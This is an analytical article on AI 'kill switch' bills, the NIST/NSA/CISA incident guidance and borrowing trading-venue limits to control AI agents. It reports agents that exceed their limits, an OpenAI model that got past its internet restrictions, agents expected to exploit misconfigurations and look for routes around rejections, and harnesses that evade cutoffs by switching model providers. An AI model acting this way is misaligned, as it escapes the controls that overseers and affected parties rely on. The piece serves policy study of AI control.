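Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed a simpler AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the US would have to give it a kill switch, but the seller would decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared the open-ended duty would extend to search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for prescription analysis. He suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as a delay.

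One senator's objection doesn't show how the whole Senate would vote, but wider negotiations were not going well either. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* lists two more House bills from September. Tom Kean Jr, a New Jersey Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act. The bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop standards for controlling AI agents. Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, complains that nobody can see the agents running in American networks or verify who built them, so the bill is partly about attribution.

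California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September that sets up a panel of experts to draft a safety guide and tells them to consider a kill switch for advanced AI. Gulf News reports that the panel is also to recommend independent checks of whether such shutoffs work. The order doesn't require companies to install a kill switch. About two years earlier, Newsom vetoed a state bill that would have required them to.

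### Voluntary guidance

In October 2026, NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for the most advanced AI systems. The guide sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents with little human supervision. It may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

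Much of the guidance will be familiar to anyone who has built execution limits. Developers should give agents only the access they need and send network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved destinations. They should also have a policy for shutting agents down when an agent acts unexpectedly, a control fails, or a monitor goes down or is tampered with. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that they should confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before a restart.

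The guide introduces the term "control incident" for significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that break the operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives unauthorised financial transactions as an example. A payment agent that decides by itself to pay the wrong supplier may therefore have caused a control incident. The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused with a hidden instruction, so the same payment prompted by a planted email is an ordinary cyberattack. The distinction is useful to researchers who study why agents misbehave, but a payment cap works the same way in both cases.

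In their guide, the agencies ask developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information with the public. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that victims are still dangerously exposed. He has a point, because the guide sets no penalty for a developer that ignores this advice and waits a month to warn a victim.

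In May, CISA (2026) released joint guidance with agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK for companies that adopt agents rather than develop them. According to TechInformed, the guidance advises against giving agents broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and recommends starting with low-risk tasks.

The table shows how little of this would bind an ordinary company whose agent buys keyboards.

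| Rule or proposal | Latest status | Would the company have to be able to stop its agent? |
|---|---|---|
| RTS 6 and RTS 7 | In force | No: they cover investment firms and trading venues |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No: buying office supplies is not a high-risk use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | No, but the provider of its model might have to |
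| Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act | Fast passage blocked on 16 September | No, but the seller of its model might have to |
| California's executive order | Signed; experts to make recommendations | No |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guide | Published in October; voluntary | No |

The company may still have to pay for its agent's mistakes, as Air Canada did for a promise its chatbot made. That risk gives the company a reason to install limits, though it can choose which ones.

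### Why borrow from trading

Regulators who want to require limits on agents could start with the rules trading firms already follow. These rules can be applied without understanding a program's reasons, so they suit language models. They also leave most of the numbers to the firm. Under RTS 6, for example, the firm decides how many shares make an order too large, and ESMA expects it to have evidence for its choice. Legislators could similarly require the owner of a sales agent to limit how many emails it sends, without knowing the right number themselves. The owner would have to justify the limit from past records and test every year that the limit still blocks anything above it.

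Trading rules fit AI agents that trade almost exactly, because a broker or exchange receives the same kind of order whether a model or an older program wrote it. The rules are harder to apply to agents that write, pay or delete.

The first problem in applying trading rules to AI agents is that many agent actions have no common unit. A share order has a quantity and usually a price, so regulators can write one rule for every firm and compare the results. Payments and refunds are similar enough for this to work too. An email or a deletion has no natural size, and two companies that score severity from 1 to 10 may mean different things by a 5. A regulator could require a cap on the number of recipients, or human approval for permanent deletions, but it would have to write separate rules for each kind of action. That would take years and leave gaps whenever agents got a new tool.

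Registration is another difference. An exchange knows its members and can suspend them, and each member knows its clients, but anyone can start an AI agent without telling a regulator. Banks and brokers can partly make up for this because they verify who owns each account. India already requires exchanges to approve algorithms. Aristidou expects "Know Your Agent" checks to join the "Know Your Customer" checks that financial firms already do. In a lawsuit, she says, the first question may be whether anyone can reconstruct what happened, including what the user authorised, which version of the agent acted and which controls applied. Registering principals is probably more practical than registering agents, which change with every update.

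### Agents that look for another route

When an exchange rejects an order from a simple trading algorithm, the algorithm stops or retries as its programmers specified. An AI agent may instead look for a way around the rejection. The OpenAI model that got past its internet restrictions in September behaved this way, and according to the October guide, developers should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

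The yearly review in RTS 6 would not test such an agent well. It doubles the number of messages to see whether the controls can cope with a heavy load, but an agent that finds an unguarded login needs only one message. A rule for AI agents should therefore include a test in which people, or another AI system, try to get past the limits. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend such tests, but advise developers to use AI testers only where an escape could not harm anything critical.

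This difference is partly one of degree. Trading controls already have to deal with people who work around them. In 2018, Citigroup's staff split an order after an exchange rejected it for being too large. An AI agent can try many more workarounds in an hour, including some that nobody at the firm has thought of.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes limiting this tendency directly. It divides an agent's "agency" into three properties: how rigidly it keeps its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking people, and how persistently it pursues a goal when something blocks it. Software would estimate each property from the model's internal activity and adjust that activity to keep the property near a chosen level. Regulators could then set a lower maximum for a hospital than for a research laboratory, and insurers could charge more for a more persistent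 agent.

Limiting agency addresses the right behaviour, but Boddy and Joseph report no experiment showing that the method works for agency, and they say it needs testing. An agency limit would also be hard to enforce. An inspector can check a $500 payment cap by trying to pay $501, but checking an agency limit requires access to the model's internals and confidence in the software that reads them. Even an agent with little persistence can pay the wrong supplier on its first attempt. At best, agency limits could supplement caps on actions.

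### Services that can act as venues

Trading rules also depend on orders passing through a broker and an exchange, where a few firms can enforce limits on everyone. AI agents act through thousands of unrelated services, but some handle so much agent activity that regulators could give them duties like those of an exchange.

| Action | Service most like a venue | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Paying from a bank account or card | The bank or card network | Cryptocurrency in a wallet that the agent controls |
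| Renting servers | The cloud service | Machines that the owner already has |
| Sending email | The mail service | A mail server that the owner runs |
| Getting a model's next decision | The model provider | Another provider, or a private copy of a model |
| Changing files on the owner's own computer | None | Everything |

The Kill Switch Act relies on the model provider, which is often easy to replace. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains why in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*. An agent consists of a model and a "harness", the software that gives the model its tools and memory. If OpenAI cuts off a harness, the harness can switch to Anthropic, then to a model on another company's cloud, and then to one from abroad. Nguyen says a harness can be as short as 20 or 30 lines of code and can run anywhere, so the only guaranteed way to stop one would be to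 shut down the whole internet.

His conclusion goes too far for many kinds of harm. A purchasing agent that changes models still has the same company card, and the bank can decline the next payment without finding the harness or knowing which model it uses. For agents that spend money, a duty on banks to offer hard caps, holds and immediate cancellation would therefore be harder to evade than a duty on model developers. The switch at the model provider is still useful if one model develops a fault that affects thousands of customers at once.

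### Private copies of open models

Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. Gulf News points out that a provider's control over its own service doesn't cover copies that other people run. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that shutting down a model on a customer's own machine requires remote access to that machine, which the customer may remove.

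The Kill Switch Act does little about downloaded copies of a model. Someone who runs a copy only for themselves doesn't offer it to others and earns nothing close to $500 million from it. The company that published the model might also earn less than that, and even if the Act covered it, the company could stop only its own service. When updating the definitions, the Secretary would have to consider how developers release their weights, but a new definition wouldn't provide a way to stop copies that people have already downloaded.

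Rep. Ted Lieu's priority is closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. He points out in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that advanced closed models are already breaking into other companies. That is a fair reason to start with them, though it leaves open-weight models for a later law.

An agent running on a private machine still needs a bank to pay from an ordinary account and a cloud service to rent more computers. Limits at those services would apply to the agent as they do to any other customer. They would not stop it from attacking a badly protected website, sending messages from its own server or deleting its owner's files. The website's operator would have to defend against the attack, and the agent's owner would have to choose to install limits.

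### The dispute over compulsory shutdowns

The US government has already used a law written for another purpose to shut down an AI service. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models. The order covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't separate American users from everyone else, so it had to disable the models for all of them. Mondaq reports that British customers lost access without warning.

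Attribution could have made this stop much narrower by letting Americans keep working, if Anthropic had been able to verify nationality at scale. The bill's requirement to be able to suspend a single account or pattern of use would help in some future emergencies, but not with an order that depends on user data the company doesn't collect.

People on both sides of the debate can cite this episode. Lieu argues that Washington had to improvise with a trade law that defined no risk thresholds and offered no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article by Alan Rozenshtein, who likewise finds that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent framework for when to use it. Critics of a mandate can reply that the episode shows how disruptive such a power is.

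Shutting down an AI model is a serious risk for companies that have built it into their work. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a shutdown could interrupt their operations overnight and cause economic harm if the government used this power too readily or without clear standards. Small companies are more exposed because they are more likely to depend on a single model. There is also a dispute, which IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* discusses, over whether the software vendor or the customer's own technology chief should be able to order a shutdown. The Kill Switch Act partly addresses the risk of disruption by requiring the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and by allowing a change to a backup or earlier version. A backup works only if the company has tested it beforehand, and an older model from the same provider may have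 the same fault.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) argues against the bill, which it says many see as a knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face attack. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. One of the article's stronger objections comes from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. The July attack supports him, because it had been over for a week when OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so the government could not have ordered the right company to stop in time.

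Thierer also warns that a mandate could become a "false baseline of safety" that companies meet and never exceed. Trading offers some support for this too, since Knight and Citigroup had controls that the rules required, but those controls missed important cases. Without a mandate, though, companies may not reach even that baseline. OpenAI announced Control Room only after an automatic stop had failed.

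These objections apply mainly to the government's power to order a shutdown. The case for requiring companies to be able to stop their own models is much stronger. Such a requirement doesn't depend on officials noticing an incident, and a company that can reliably stop one account has less need to shut down a whole service. Kennedy's proposal contains only this requirement, though Paul's worry about its scope would still need an answer.

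The power to give orders is also easier to misuse. Thierer thinks officials are far more likely to misuse it than to stop an emergency with it. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary decides whether a covered incident has occurred, orders the response and hears the first appeal. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and must obey in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and if the Secretary does not answer, the request is denied. A mistaken order could therefore stay in force for a week before the internal review ends. The company can also go to a federal appeals court, and the Secretary must explain each order to Congress.

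Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. A company that only just falls under the bill earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so it could hardly afford to refuse, even if it thought the order unlawful. A company earning $50 billion a year would make $20 million in about three and a half hours.

The bill sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting it. Limit Up-Limit Down has both, as well as a published threshold, and trading can resume without anyone having to persuade an official. An AI emergency may last longer than a five-minute trading pause, and its cause may take weeks to find. Even so, an order could expire after three days unless the Secretary renewed it with written reasons, and it could specify the test the model must pass before returning to service.
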